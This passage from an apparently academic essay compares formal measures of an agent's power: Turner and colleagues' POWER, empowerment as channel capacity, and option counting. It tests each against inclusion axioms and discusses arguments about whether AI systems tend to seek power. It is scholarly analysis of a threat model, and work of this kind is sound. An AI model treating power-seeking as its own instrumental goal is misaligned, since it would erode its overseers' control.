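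Within this family of scores, anyone who denies that larger menus are at least as good has to name a future taste that they would rather be less able to satisfy. Dekel and co-authors think people sometimes can, and mention temptation, cases where commitment brings a strategic advantage, and menus so long that they are tiring to read. The corresponding claim is harder to accept for a measure of power. If a goal had negative weight, an agent would lose power by becoming better able to achieve it, even if the agent were free not to pursue it.

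### POWER in Kreps's form

POWER is an expected best choice, with reward functions as the tastes and futures as the items on the menu. Let $G(s)$ be the set of visit distributions from $s$ with the start state dropped and the rest rescaled, as in the previous section. The definition that Turner and colleagues give is then

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\left[\max_{g\in G(s)}\langle g,R\rangle\right].$$

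The average over $\mathcal D$ replaces Kreps's sum. Each future's value is linear in the future, just as expected utility is linear in a lottery. Probabilities are never negative, so every goal enters the average with positive weight.

The proof that POWER obeys the weak inclusion axiom takes two lines. If $G(s')\subseteq G(s)$, then

$$\max_{g\in G(s')}\langle g,R\rangle\ \le\ \max_{g\in G(s)}\langle g,R\rangle\quad\text{for every } R,$$

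$$\text{and hence}\quad \mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s',\gamma)\ \le\ \mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma).$$

The first line is the dominance order from the last section, and the second follows because averaging preserves an inequality that holds in every case. Rewards can be correlated, lopsided or known in advance, as long as the average exists. The same argument works even if only the convex hulls are nested, because the best value over a hull always occurs at one of its corners.

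The proof needs the same $\mathcal D$ on both sides. If gaining an option changed what the agent was likely to want, we would be comparing averages over two different sets of goals, and the larger menu could score lower. The proof also needs an agent that finds the best future for each goal.

The result also applies to free information, which Tarsney points out enlarges a menu. An agent that learns something before acting can still get any lottery it could have had without learning it, by taking the same action whatever it learns. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. An agent that can't look first wins with probability 1/2 whatever its strategy, while an agent that can look first can choose any probability of winning from 0 to 1. Tarsney connects this to I. J. Good's 1966 theorem that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected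 utility.

### Futures that match only after renaming

The two-line proof fails when one state's futures contain a relabelled copy of another's futures but not those futures themselves. In the running example from the last section, the right state has a relabelled copy of the left state's two futures, plus one more. If $\mathcal D$ puts all its weight on a goal that rewards only the left state, POWER is 1 on the left and 0 on the right, so the state with fewer options scores higher.

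For such pairs, Turner and colleagues prove a weaker result. They start with a distribution over reward functions and consider the family of distributions obtained by permuting which states get which rewards. If the futures of $s$ include a copy of the non-dominated futures of $s'$, then $s$ has strictly higher POWER than $s'$ for at least as many members of this family as the other way round. This is because the swap that creates the copy turns each distribution that favours $s'$ into a different one that favours $s$. So $s$ scores at least as high as $s'$ for at least half of the family.

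"At least as many" allows a tie, even when one state clearly offers more. Permuting the goal of being in the left state gives one distribution for each state in the environment. The left state scores higher when the goal is to be in the left state or its neighbour, and the right state scores higher when it is to be in the right state or its neighbour. Both score zero for every other goal, so they tie at two each. If rewards are instead independent and uniform, permuting them doesn't change the distribution, so the family has only one member. Under that distribution, the right state scores higher, at about 0.67 to 0.59 when $\gamma=0.9$.

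That lead is easy to overturn. If we mix the uniform rewards with the goal of being in the left state, the left state scores higher once that goal has a probability above 3/41, or about 7 per cent. No mixture can put Small ahead of Large, because the futures of Small are among those of Large once we drop the start states.

Tarsney gives an example in which the larger menu isn't chosen by more agents, even under a prior that treats all outcomes alike. One branch leads to a single lottery, with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for A, B and C. The other offers a choice between two lotteries, with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, or 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping the names A and B turns the single lottery into the first of the pair, so the second branch contains a copy of the first branch plus an extra lottery. But an agent that prefers A to B takes the first branch, one that prefers B to A takes the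 second, and the two kinds of agent are equally likely. The extra lottery helps only agents that would choose the second branch without it. It still raises the expected value of the best choice, from 0.5 to about 0.53 with independent uniform utilities, which shows that a menu's average value and the proportion of goals that favour it are different quantities.

### When most goals avoid the state with more POWER

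The same difference explains an apparent counterexample in which one option set literally contains the other. Turner and colleagues describe a process in which an agent chooses between two states. With independent uniform rewards and $\gamma=1$, the first state has POWER 3/4 and the second has 2/3, and the first state's long-run options include all of the second's and at least one more. Yet moving to the first state is optimal with probability only 1/3, compared with 2/3 for the second.

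A small process shows how this happens. From the start, an agent can go to a Lobby or to a Fork. In the Lobby, it can stay for good or move on to the Fork. At the Fork, it must choose A or B and then stay there. In the long run, an agent in the Lobby can end up in three places (the Lobby, A or B), and an agent at the Fork can end up in two. With independent uniform rewards, the Lobby has a POWER of 3/4 and the Fork 2/3, the same as Large and Small.

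The Lobby has the highest reward of the three states with probability 1/3, in which case the agent should go there and stay. Otherwise A or B is best, and the agent goes straight to the Fork, because going through the Lobby would mean spending a step somewhere worse and arriving one step later. So for two-thirds of goals, the agent bypasses the Lobby even though it has more POWER than the Fork.

None of this violates the inclusion axiom, which compares what an agent can do from the Lobby with what it can do from the Fork. The Lobby's long-run menu contains the Fork's, and its score is higher, as the axiom requires. The probability that a move is optimal, by contrast, depends on the journey from a third state, and it gives a goal for which the Fork is barely better the same weight as one for which the Lobby is much better. An agent that went to the Fork when the Lobby was best loses an average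 of 1/4 of a unit of reward at every step, forever, while an agent that took the detour when A or B was best loses an average of 3/8 of a unit, once. Turner and colleagues say that the probability of optimality tracks something like a median of optimal value, while POWER is a mean.

Ignoring the journey reverses which of the two moves is more likely. Suppose the agent cares only about where it ends up and breaks ties by tossing a coin, as in Tarsney's model. When the Lobby is best, it goes there. When A or B is best, both routes lead to the same result, so it goes to the Lobby half the time. It therefore chooses the Lobby with probability 2/3. Tarsney proves more generally that if one branch's set of lotteries contains the other's, an agent with a randomly generated utility function is at least as likely to choose the branch with the larger set, and strictly more likely if the sets differ.

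*Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, an earlier note on Turner's research, gave pretty good odds that some theorem would show that agents tend to seek states with more control from any starting point. The Lobby rules out that general claim for POWER, since most goals favour the Fork, but it doesn't affect the claim about menus.

Thorstad draws a related distinction in objecting to arguments that AI systems will seek power. Something can raise the chances of achieving many goals even if agents with those goals wouldn't pursue it. Money is useful for almost anything, but it doesn't follow that someone who wants money would rob a bank, since the same person may also care about fairness and the law. Expected best choice is compatible with this distinction because it scores what an agent could do once it had the money. Robbing a bank is a way of getting from one menu to another,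 and it has its own drawbacks.

How much an agent would risk for a larger menu also depends on its goal. Suppose that trying to reach Large instead of Small carries some chance of ending in a place worth 0. An agent that values A most would accept no risk, because Small already offers A. An agent for which C is worth 1, and A and B are worth 1/2 each, would accept any risk below one half.

### Does the distribution over goals do all the work?

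The most serious objection to expected best choice is that its scores come from the choice of $\mathcal D$ and show little about power. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that Turner and colleagues assume almost nothing about how designers pick a system's reward function. Their theorem counts permutations of rewards, but anyone worried about AI wants to know what will happen given the choices designers will actually make. Turner and colleagues partly concede this, noting that some permutations may be likelier than others to be specified in practice and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they think it may be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

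The objection has no force when one menu literally contains the other. The proof for POWER holds for every distribution over goals, including one that describes designers' habits perfectly and one that puts all its weight on a single known goal. Up to randomising, nested menus are also the only ones ranked the same way under every distribution, because if any goal reverses the ranking, a distribution can put all its weight on that goal. Someone who trusts no distribution can keep only the rankings that hold under all of them, which gives the dominance order.

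In all other cases, the ranking can depend on the prior over agents' goals. Tarsney proves that we can't use any complete ranking of decision problems to predict which branch agents are more likely to choose unless we know more about their goals. The proof compares two menus. With three outcomes, the first menu lets an agent eliminate any one outcome and leaves the other two equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 3/5 and leaves the others at 1/5 each. Neither menu contains the other, and renaming the outcomes doesn't change this because both menus treat all three alike.

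Suppose an agent is easy to please, valuing two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0. Its best choice from the first menu has an expected utility of 1, compared with 4/5 from the second. If the agent is instead hard to please, valuing one outcome at 1 and the other two at 0, the figures are 1/2 and 3/5. Easily pleased agents want to avoid the worst outcome, while the others want the highest chance of the one outcome they like. In a mixed population, the first menu has the higher expected best choice if more than a third of agents are easy to please. It also scores higher, by 0.625 to 0.6, if utilities are independent and uniformly distributed. Tarsney concludes that a notion of power that ignores where goals come from must either leave such pairs unranked or fail to predict what agents will choose.

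The score depends as much on how much each goal is worth as on how likely it is. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, explains why choices between menus cannot separate the two. Multiplying a taste's probability by some factor and dividing its utilities by the same factor leaves every menu's score unchanged. Kreps's diner might crave steak with probability 0.9 and chicken with probability 0.1, valuing each at 1 when craved, or might crave each with probability 0.5, valuing steak at 1.8 and chicken at 0.2. In both cases, steak alone scores 0.9, chicken alone scores 0.1, and a menu with both scores 1. Putting all rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, as the uniform distribution does, is therefore a decision about how much each goal matters. Like the choice of probabilities, it can determine which of two menus scores higher when neither contains the other.

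The prior also determines whether a larger menu scores strictly higher or only ties. Let A and B have independent uniform rewards between 0 and 1 as before, but let C's reward be uniform between 0 and $c$, with $c$ at most 1. The gain in POWER from Small to Large is then $c^3/12$, which is 1/12 when $c$ is 1, 1/96 when $c$ is 1/2, and less than 0.0001 when $c$ is 1/10. If C's reward is always below those of A and B, the gain is zero. The gain is never negative, because the agent can always choose not to go to C.

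If the prior $\mathcal D$ gives positive probability to every region of possible goals, POWER strictly increases whenever the hull grows, so it satisfies the strict inclusion axiom for hulls, although the increase may be tiny. Tarsney's argument starts from a goal under which some new lottery beats everything on the old menu by a margin $\delta$. The new lottery still wins if the utility of each outcome changes by less than $\delta/2$. The goals within that distance fill a region of positive volume, so $\mathcal D$ gives them positive probability. The same argument applies to visit distributions if they are rescaled so that their entries add up to 1.

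Sometimes almost any prior over goals ranks the larger menu higher. Suppose an agent in a state called Clumsy can aim for A, B or C, but hits its target only 80 per cent of the time and ends up in each of the other two 10 per cent of the time. Clumsy's hull is a small triangle strictly inside Large's, with a gap on every side. Unless the agent is indifferent among all three outcomes, Large lets it shift some probability from a worse outcome to a better one, so its optimal value is strictly higher there. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power may enlarge an agent's menu in roughly this way. With independent uniform rewards, Clumsy has POWER 0.675 and Large has 0.75.

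## The case for measuring power as channel capacity

Empowerment doesn't require a distribution over goals, unlike the expected value of the best choice. It measures an agent's influence rather than its success, and it satisfies the weak inclusion axiom. But some actions that would help an agent reach its goals add nothing to its empowerment.

### Influence that leaves a trace

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wanted a quantity that an organism or robot could try to increase when it had no specific task. Salge and colleagues describe it as local, universal and task-independent. An agent should be able to compute it from how its surroundings respond, without a model of the whole world, and the same formula should apply to any body in any environment. Klyubin and co-authors give the examples of money in a bank account, status in a group of chimpanzees and the concentration of sugar around a bacterium.

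The argument is partly biological. Natural selection gives an organism very little feedback, so evolution can't supply a separate response to every situation. A general sense of which situations leave the organism well prepared could make up for the missing responses. Salge and colleagues use this idea to form hypotheses about how animals behave and what evolution favours, but note that research on empowerment has not yet settled them.

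On this view, influence counts only if it shows up in what the agent later senses. An agent with no perceptible influence has zero empowerment, which Salge and colleagues treat as equivalent to death. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the information between an action $A$ and the next state $S'$ into two parts:

$$I(A;S')=H(S')-H(S'\mid A).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. The first term is large when the agent's actions lead to varied outcomes, and the second is small when each action has a predictable result. Suppose a roulette wheel sends an agent to one of four rooms with equal probability, whatever the agent does. All four rooms are possible, but both terms are 2 bits, so empowerment is zero.

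Maximising empowerment can produce sensible behaviour without any other goal. In a grid world built by Ji and colleagues, where a key opens extra areas, an agent rewarded only for being in highly empowered states fetched the key and carried it to the centre of the room. Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*, gave a simulated hopping robot no objective except empowerment. After a fall, it recovered into a crouch and stayed balanced. Both demonstrations used small or simulated worlds, but the first fits the inclusion axiom well, since an agent with the key can put it down and so can do whatever an agent without it can do.

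### A larger set of actions can imitate a smaller one

Each action produces a probability distribution over later states. If Large has all of Small's actions and some others, an agent in Large can never take the extra actions and choose among the rest with the same probabilities as an agent in Small. It then transmits the same number of bits. Capacity is the maximum number of bits over all ways of choosing, so Large's capacity is at least as high as Small's.

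The argument also works when the actions differ but one hull of outcome distributions contains the other. As Nasser proves, each action $x$ in the smaller set then has a recipe $V(x'\mid x)$, which gives the probabilities for picking an action $x'$ from the larger set so that the outcome has the same distribution as under $x$. Take any way of choosing $x$, including the one that achieves the smaller set's capacity. The agent draws $x$, follows its recipe to draw $x'$, and performs $x'$. The later state $S$ depends on $x$ only through $x'$, so

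$$I(X;S)\ \le\ I(X';S)\ \le\ \text{capacity of the larger set}.$$

The proof starts with the data-processing inequality, which holds because a message can't gain information by passing through an intermediate stage. The left side can be as high as the smaller set's capacity, which completes the proof. For empowerment over $n$ steps, we treat each sequence of $n$ actions as a single action.

Claude Shannon's broader comparison of channels also allows processing of the output. Nasser (2017), in *A Characterization of the Shannon Ordering of Communication Channels*, recalls Shannon's result that if one channel contains another in this sense, any code for the contained channel has a counterpart on the containing one that is the same length and at least as reliable. Renaming states is one way to process the output, so empowerment satisfies inclusion even when one state's outcomes contain only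 a relabelled copy of another's. POWER is guaranteed to do so only if swapping the names leaves the distribution over goals unchanged. In the earlier example, the prisoner who can walk freely among three cells has $\log_2 3\approx1.585$ bits of one-step empowerment, and the person confined to a two-room flat has 1 bit. Empowerment therefore ranks the prisoner higher, which is a reason to reject it for anyone who finds that ranking absurd.

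These proofs assume that futures are distributions over the state at a fixed step. If futures are instead just the possible end states, empowerment violates the weak axiom. Shaky and Large can both lead to A, B or C, but Shaky's best route to C is a coin toss between A and C. Shaky's capacity is therefore $\log_2 2.25\approx1.17$ bits, between Small's 1 and Large's 1.585. Delay causes a similar failure. A state whose only move leads to Small has zero empowerment at one step, although it eventually offers the same end states as Small. At two steps, both have 1 bit.

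Empowerment also depends on what the agent can sense. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) defines it as the channel capacity from the agent's actions to the reading of a sensor, which picks out the parts of the future state that the agent wants to control. Inclusion still holds if the sensor is the same in both situations, because applying it to nested sets of distributions leaves them nested. Inclusion can fail if the sensors differ. For example, someone in a pitch-dark hall with three exits may have less empowerment than someone in a lit hall with two of the same exits.

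### The smallest ball around the outcomes

A second proof of inclusion also shows exactly when an extra action is worth nothing. It uses *relative entropy*, also called divergence:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log_2\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

This measures how strongly, on average, an outcome drawn from $p$ favours $p$ over $q$ as the explanation. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and infinite when $p$ can produce an outcome that $q$ rules out. It isn't a true distance, since $D(p\,\|\,q)$ and $D(q\,\|\,p)$ usually differ, but we can still speak of a ball around a centre $q$, made up of every distribution whose divergence from $q$ is below some limit or equal to it. The capacity of a set of actions is the radius of the smallest ball that covers all of their outcome distributions:

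$$C=\min_q\ \max_i\ D(p_i\,\|\,q).$$

Eysenbach and colleagues credit this result to Gallager and Ryabko, and apply it to the sets of visit distributions discussed earlier. In Small, the centre gives A and B equal probability, and each certain outcome is 1 bit from it. In Large, the centre gives A, B and C equal probability, and each certain outcome is $\log_2 3$ bits from it.

To prove the formula, suppose the agent picks action $i$ with probability $w_i$, and let $\bar p$ be the resulting overall distribution of outcomes. The information it transmits is the average divergence of its actions from $\bar p$. Measuring from any other centre $q$ adds a correction:

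$$\sum_i w_i\,D(p_i\,\|\,q)=I(w)+D(\bar p\,\|\,q).$$

If the weights achieve capacity and $q^*$ is the resulting outcome distribution, the right side becomes $C+D(q^*\,\|\,q)$. For any centre $q$, some action must be at least as far away as this average. So no ball of radius less than $C$ can cover all the actions, and a ball of radius exactly $C$ can do so only if its centre is $q^*$.

It remains to show that the ball of radius $C$ around $q^*$ covers every action. Suppose some action $p$ lay outside it. Shifting a small probability $\varepsilon$ to $p$ would then increase the information transmitted by about $\varepsilon\,(D(p\,\|\,q^*)-C)$. (If the divergence is infinite, the gain is larger still.) But the weights already achieve the maximum, so no such action exists.

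Channel capacity satisfies inclusion because any ball that contains a set also contains its subsets, so a set needs a ball at least as large as any of its subsets does. Mixtures of actions don't change the size of the ball, because divergence from a fixed centre is greatest at a corner of the hull.

### When a new action adds nothing

A new action raises capacity exactly when its outcome distribution lies outside the current ball. If the distribution lies inside or on the edge, the old ball still covers every action. If it lies outside, no ball of radius $C$ covers every action, because the ball around the old centre misses the new action and a ball around any other centre misses at least one old action.

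Suppose an agent has two actions, with these probabilities of leading to A, B and C:

$$a_1=(0.8,\,0.1,\,0.1),\qquad a_2=(0.1,\,0.8,\,0.1).$$

By symmetry, the best strategy uses each half the time, so the centre is $(0.45, 0.45, 0.1)$. The capacity is the divergence of either action from it:

$$0.8\log_2\frac{0.8}{0.45}+0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.45}+0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.1}\approx0.447\text{ bits}.$$

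Now add a third action, $a_3=(0.35,0.35,0.3)$. Its divergence from the centre is

$$0.7\log_2\frac{0.35}{0.45}+0.3\log_2\frac{0.3}{0.1}\approx0.222\text{ bits}.$$

This is well inside the ball, so $a_3$ adds nothing to capacity. Yet no mixture of $a_1$ and $a_2$ can reproduce it, because every such mixture leads to C with probability 0.1. Capacity therefore fails the strict inclusion axiom for hulls. Adding $a_3$ triples the agent's best chance of reaching C, from 10 to 30 per cent, without changing its empowerment.

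Someone who thinks of power as influence could reply that using $a_3$ means giving up a chance to use $a_1$ or $a_2$, whose results are easier to tell apart, so having $a_3$ doesn't help the agent convey more information through its actions. But this only explains why the score ignores $a_3$. If power is supposed to track what an agent could achieve, ignoring such a large improvement for one goal is a serious defect. With independent uniform rewards and end states that the agent never leaves, adding $a_3$ raises POWER by $1/135$, from about 0.617 to 0.624.

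Ignored actions are common when an agent has many options. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, unless several options are equally far from the centre, a strategy that achieves capacity uses no more distinct options than there are states. A process with $|\mathcal S|$ states and $|\mathcal A|$ actions can have as many as $|\mathcal A|^{|\mathcal S|}$ corners, each of them the best future for some goal. Eysenbach and colleagues also describe a three-state process in which the strategy uses only two options. Removing all the unused options would not lower capacity, but it would make the agent worse at some goals.

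Ji and colleagues find a link between empowerment and rewards. They draw each state's reward independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and the same suitably scaled variance, and let the agent pick whichever of its learned skills best suits the rewards. Its expected reward is then at least about half the information its skills transmit, measured in nats. Because this is only a lower bound, the agent may still expect less reward from a state where its skills transmit more information. In one of their examples, a state with two reliable options has more empowerment than a state with three unreliable ones but supports worse performance.

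Small and Clumsy show the same reversal. Clumsy has slightly higher POWER than Small, but its capacity is about 0.663 bits, below Small's 1 bit, because actions in Clumsy miss their target one time in five. Neither hull contains the other, so both scores are consistent with the axiom.

### Why no set of goals reproduces capacity

The worthless action can become useful when the agent gains other actions. Suppose the agent with $a_1$ and $a_2$ also gets

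$$a_4=(0.9,\,0.1,\,0),\qquad a_5=(0.1,\,0.9,\,0).$$

These steer between A and B more reliably and never lead to C. Without $a_3$, the new capacity is about 0.562 bits, and the centre moves to roughly $(0.489,0.489,0.021)$. Outcome C, which had probability 0.1 at the old centre, is now rare. An action that leads to C 30 per cent of the time therefore stands out much more. The divergence of $a_3$ from the new centre is

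$$0.7\log_2\frac{0.35}{0.489}+0.3\log_2\frac{0.3}{0.021}\approx0.81\text{ bits},$$

using the unrounded centre. This exceeds 0.562, so adding $a_3$ now raises capacity, to about 0.585 bits. The optimal strategy uses $a_3$ about 12 per cent of the time, splits the rest between $a_4$ and $a_5$, and drops $a_1$ and $a_2$ altogether.

| Available actions | Capacity (bits) | POWER, uniform rewards |
|---|---|---|
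| $a_1,a_2$ | 0.447 | 0.617 |
| $a_1,a_2,a_3$ | 0.447 | 0.624 |
| $a_1,a_2,a_4,a_5$ | 0.562 | 0.642 |
| all five | 0.585 | 0.649 |

Channel capacity violates Kreps's second axiom, which requires that if adding an option to a menu doesn't make the menu more valuable, adding it to a larger menu that contains the first doesn't either. Any measure that values a menu by the expected value of its best option satisfies this axiom, so capacity can't be such a measure, whatever goals we use and however likely each one is. Rescaling capacity doesn't help, because the axiom concerns only how menus are ranked.

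The two measures agree more closely in a deterministic world, where capacity ranks states by how many states can be reached from each, so it satisfies both of Kreps's axioms. The conflict arises because noisy actions can resemble one another to different degrees, and how distinct an action looks depends on which others are available.

This makes capacity hard to interpret as a sum of what individual options are worth. In the example, POWER gains the same $1/135$ from $a_3$ whether or not the agent has $a_4$ and $a_5$, because $a_3$ is best only for goals that rank C above both A and B, and for those goals $a_4$ and $a_5$ are no better than $a_1$ and $a_2$. Capacity measures how well the whole set of options works as a code. It is consistent to value that, but it isn't the same as being ready for an unknown goal.

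### What end states leave out

The original version of empowerment ignores routes, so it gives the same value to the two starting states that Turner and colleagues compare. From each, an agent goes through a black state to a red one. Suppose there are two states of each colour and the agent stays in whichever red state it reaches. The first starting state allows two routes, because each black state leads to its own red state, and the second allows four, because each black state leads to both. From either start, the agent can be in one of two states after any number of steps, so empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon.

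The choice of horizon $n$ causes another problem. Turner and colleagues show a state whose empowerment depends on whether $n$ is even, so it doesn't converge as $n$ grows. For example, an agent might have to alternate between a hallway and any one of four rooms. From the hallway, it has 2 bits of empowerment when $n$ is odd and none when $n$ is even. From a room, the pattern is reversed, so the ranking of the two states flips each time $n$ increases by one. Inclusion holds at each horizon, but no horizon is obviously the right one.

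Ji and colleagues avoid a fixed horizon by observing the agent at a random time, with the discount rate $\gamma$ setting how late that time tends to be. This removes the flipping, but the starting state with two routes still has the same capacity as the one with four. The observer sees only one state, which reveals the agent's first choice if it is black and where the agent ended up if it is red. Capacity is therefore $\gamma$ bits from either starting state, so it fails the strict axiom here even without noise.

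Observing the whole trajectory breaks the tie, giving the two starting states $\log_2 2=1$ bit and $\log_2 4=2$ bits. Turner and colleagues suggest this kind of repair, using the trajectories produced by stationary policies, which always do the same thing in the same state, but they consider POWER better suited to Markov decision processes.

Once an agent can see where it has got to, it can adapt its later actions, and the measure has to allow for this. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) traces the development of such measures from Klyubin and co-authors' fixed action sequences, through a version with feedback that Capdepuy proposed in 2011, to a more general definition by Abel and co-authors in 2025. The later versions use *directed information*, which counts only influence running forward in time. For a trajectory of $T$ steps starting from $s$, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues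 define empowerment as the largest value of

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(A_{1:t};\,S_t\mid S_{0:t-1})$$

that the agent can achieve when each action may depend on everything that has happened so far. Each term measures how much the actions up to step $t$ reveal about the next state, beyond what earlier states already revealed. This version is never lower than the end-state version with fixed sequences, because a fixed sequence is one permitted way to act and the end state is part of the trajectory.

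Both proofs of inclusion also work for trajectory empowerment. We can treat a complete plan, which specifies what to do after every possible history, as a single action whose outcome is a trajectory. The plan and the states so far determine the next action, so the directed information equals the mutual information between plan and trajectory. A state whose set of trajectory distributions contains another's therefore has at least as much trajectory empowerment. As with visit distributions, we have to leave the starting state out of the record when comparing two different states.

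The trajectory version also distinguishes the left and right states from the running example. Only the agent on the right can remain at the neighbouring state. At any horizon, each agent can end in either of two states, so end-state empowerment is 1 bit for both. Over two steps, though, the left agent has three possible trajectories and the right agent has four, so their trajectory empowerment is 1.585 and 2 bits respectively.

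Trajectory empowerment counts every difference in route. Someone who can stay or cross between Home and the Office at each step has 1 bit of end-state empowerment, however long we wait. Over ten steps, the same person has $2^{10}$ possible trajectories, and so 10 bits of trajectory empowerment. If we allow only deterministic stationary policies, as in the repair that Turner and colleagues suggest, a person starting at Home has three trajectories (stay at Home, move to the Office for good, or keep alternating), and so $\log_2 3$ bits. Each version satisfies the weak axiom for its own description of futures. Which one to use depends on whether a different route to the same place is a different future. Some of the extra influence measured by counting routes may be irrelevant to any goal a person has.

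### Estimates need not inherit the guarantee

The proofs apply to exact capacity, which is easy to calculate for a handful of actions but usually out of reach for a robot or a learned model. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* notes that a trained policy can only approach the maximum. Researchers often work with a lower bound instead. One that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues attribute to Barber and Agakov uses a *decoder*, a model $r(a\mid s')$ that looks at the resulting state and assigns a probability to each action that might have caused it:

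$$I(A;S')\ \ge\ H(A)+\mathbb E\big[\log_2 r(A\mid S')\big].$$

The bound is exact when the decoder's probabilities are correct. Otherwise it falls short by an amount that can differ between states, which can reverse their ranking. Suppose the decoder for Small identifies both actions perfectly, so the estimate is 1 bit. In Large, the agent uses its three actions equally often, but the decoder is less trained and gives the true action a probability of one half. The estimate is $\log_2 3-1\approx0.585$ bits. Large contains everything in Small and has the higher capacity, but its estimate is lower.

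Simplifying the physics can cause the same kind of error. Chung and colleagues describe a standard method that replaces the dynamics with a linear approximation around doing nothing, adds some noise to the final state and assumes normally distributed actions. An algorithm called water-filling then finds the exact capacity of this simplified system. An extra motor can't lower that capacity if the power budget stays the same, because the agent can leave the motor idle. But the method can still rank two states wrongly. Suppose one cart moves 1 cm per unit of push until it hits a wall 1 cm away on either side, while another moves 0.9 cm per unit and has 9 cm of clear track in each direction. Relative to where each cart starts, the second can reach every position the first can, and many more. The linear approximation leaves out the walls, so the first cart scores higher.

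Other substitutes for capacity may violate inclusion even when computed exactly. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues report that Du and co-authors implemented a measure based on the diversity of reachable final states for an assistant meant to preserve human empowerment. Whether such a measure satisfies inclusion depends on its definition of diversity. If it used the variance of the positions that random actions lead to, two exits at 0 and 10 metres would score 25, and adding a third exit at 5 metres would lower the score to about 16.7.

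When a larger option set contains every action in a smaller one, we can ensure that its learned lower bound on capacity is at least as high. Before training on the larger set, we copy over the action probabilities and decoder from the smaller set and give the new actions zero probability. This reproduces the smaller set's score exactly, provided we can evaluate the bound without sampling error. During training, we then accept only changes that raise the score.

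## The case for counting options and reachable goals

In *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, Foster (2010) describes a graduate called Jill who wants to be a civil engineer and becomes one, and considers whether it matters if that was the only occupation open to her or one of many good ones. If we score a menu by its expected best choice, the other occupations matter only if Jill might have preferred one of them. But some economists hold that each extra occupation adds to her freedom just by being available. On that view, the obvious score for a menu is the number of options on it. For finite menus, this score satisfies even the strict inclusion axiom, because adding options to a menu always raises the count.

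### Three axioms that lead to counting

Counting looks crude, but Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, derived it from three plausible axioms about a transitive ranking of menus. In the notation of Kreps's axioms, with $\succ$ for a strictly higher rank, they are

$$\{x\}\sim\{y\},\qquad \{x,y\}\succ\{x\},$$

$$M\succsim N\ \Longleftrightarrow\ M\cup\{z\}\succsim N\cup\{z\}.$$

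The first axiom is that all single-option menus tie, because someone with one option has no choice to make, however good the option is. The second is that two options rank above either one alone. The third, *independence*, is that adding an option $z$ to two menus that both lack it doesn't change how they rank, and neither does removing it from both again.

With three options, A, B and C, the axioms settle the order of all seven menus:

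1. {A}, {B} and {C} tie, by the first axiom.
2. Since {A} and {B} tie, adding C to both shows that {A, C} and {B, C} tie. Since {B} and {C} tie, adding A to both shows that {A, B} and {A, C} tie. So all three pairs tie.
3. {A, B} beats {A}, by the second axiom. All the pairs tie with each other and so do all the single options, so every pair beats every single option.
4. Adding C to both {A, B} and {A} shows that {A, B, C} beats {A, C}, and so beats every pair.

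The same reasoning works for menus of any size. Suppose all menus with $k$ options tie, and take two menus with $k+1$ options each. If they share an option, removing it from both leaves two menus with $k$ options, which tie, and putting it back preserves the tie. If they share nothing, swapping one option on the first menu for one from the second produces a menu that shares an option with each original. This new menu ties with both, so they tie with each other. To show that $k+1$ options beat $k$, we start from {x, y} beating {x} and add the same new options to both sides, one at a time.

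Foster weakens the axioms in turn to find out which is most responsible for the result. If the second axiom requires only that two options rank at least as high as one, the only other possible ranking is one in which all menus tie. If independence also applies only to adding options and not to removing them, the possible rankings are counts with a cap. With a cap of two, for example, {A, B} ranks above {A} but ties with {A, B, C}. All these rankings satisfy the weak inclusion axiom, but only the uncapped count satisfies the strict one. Foster concludes that the key axiom is the tie between single options, which discards all information about what the options are.

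*Maximizing Freedom of Decision* (1987), an earlier axiomatic treatment by Patrick Suppes, is cautious about what such axioms establish, because many models of freedom are possible and each may capture only part of the concept.

### Red buses and blue buses

Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting a naive principle. Peragine and Romero-Medina (2001), in *On Preference, Freedom and Diversity*, describe two explanations of the problem. Amartya Sen argued that the axioms ignore whether people value the options, while Pattanaik and Xu blamed the independence axiom because it ignores how similar the options are.

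Their later example of buses and trains shows the problem. A traveller who can only take a blue bus ties with one who can only take a red train. If both can now also take a red bus, independence requires them to tie again. But the second traveller can now choose between a bus and a train, while the first can choose only the colour of the bus.

In 2000, Pattanaik and Xu proposed scoring each menu by the smallest number of groups it can be sorted into so that every two options in a group are similar. The two buses form one group, while a bus and a train need two. This score still satisfies the weak inclusion axiom, because any grouping of the larger menu also groups the options on a smaller menu inside it, so the smaller menu never needs more groups. It fails the strict axiom by design, since it was meant to give no credit for a second colour of bus.

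Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, contrasts counting options with ranking menus by the range of options they cover. If we measure range by the distance between the two most different options, for example, adding an option can't reduce it, and adding one that lies between those two leaves it unchanged. So people who disagree about how to count can still agree on the weak axiom.

### Where the theories agree

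In a deterministic world with a fixed number of steps, counting, empowerment and one version of expected best choice all rank menus in the same order. Suppose an agent can reach $k$ of $N$ possible end states. The count is $k$, and empowerment is $\log_2 k$. If the agent wants exactly one end state, and each of the $N$ is equally likely to be the one it wants, its expected best choice is worth $k/N$. For a given $N$, all three scores depend only on $k$ and increase with it.

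If some tastes are more likely than others, expected best choice becomes a weighted count of end states, where each state's weight is the probability that the agent will want it. Weighted counts also satisfy the weak inclusion axiom, and they satisfy the strict one if every weight is positive.

Tastes don't have to be all or nothing for the agreement to hold. Foster discusses a measure that Kenneth Arrow proposed in 1995, which is the expected best choice over a set of possible preferences. Suppose every strict ordering of the $N$ options is equally likely, and an option's utility is the number of options that it beats or ties with, including itself. A menu of $k$ options then has an average best utility of

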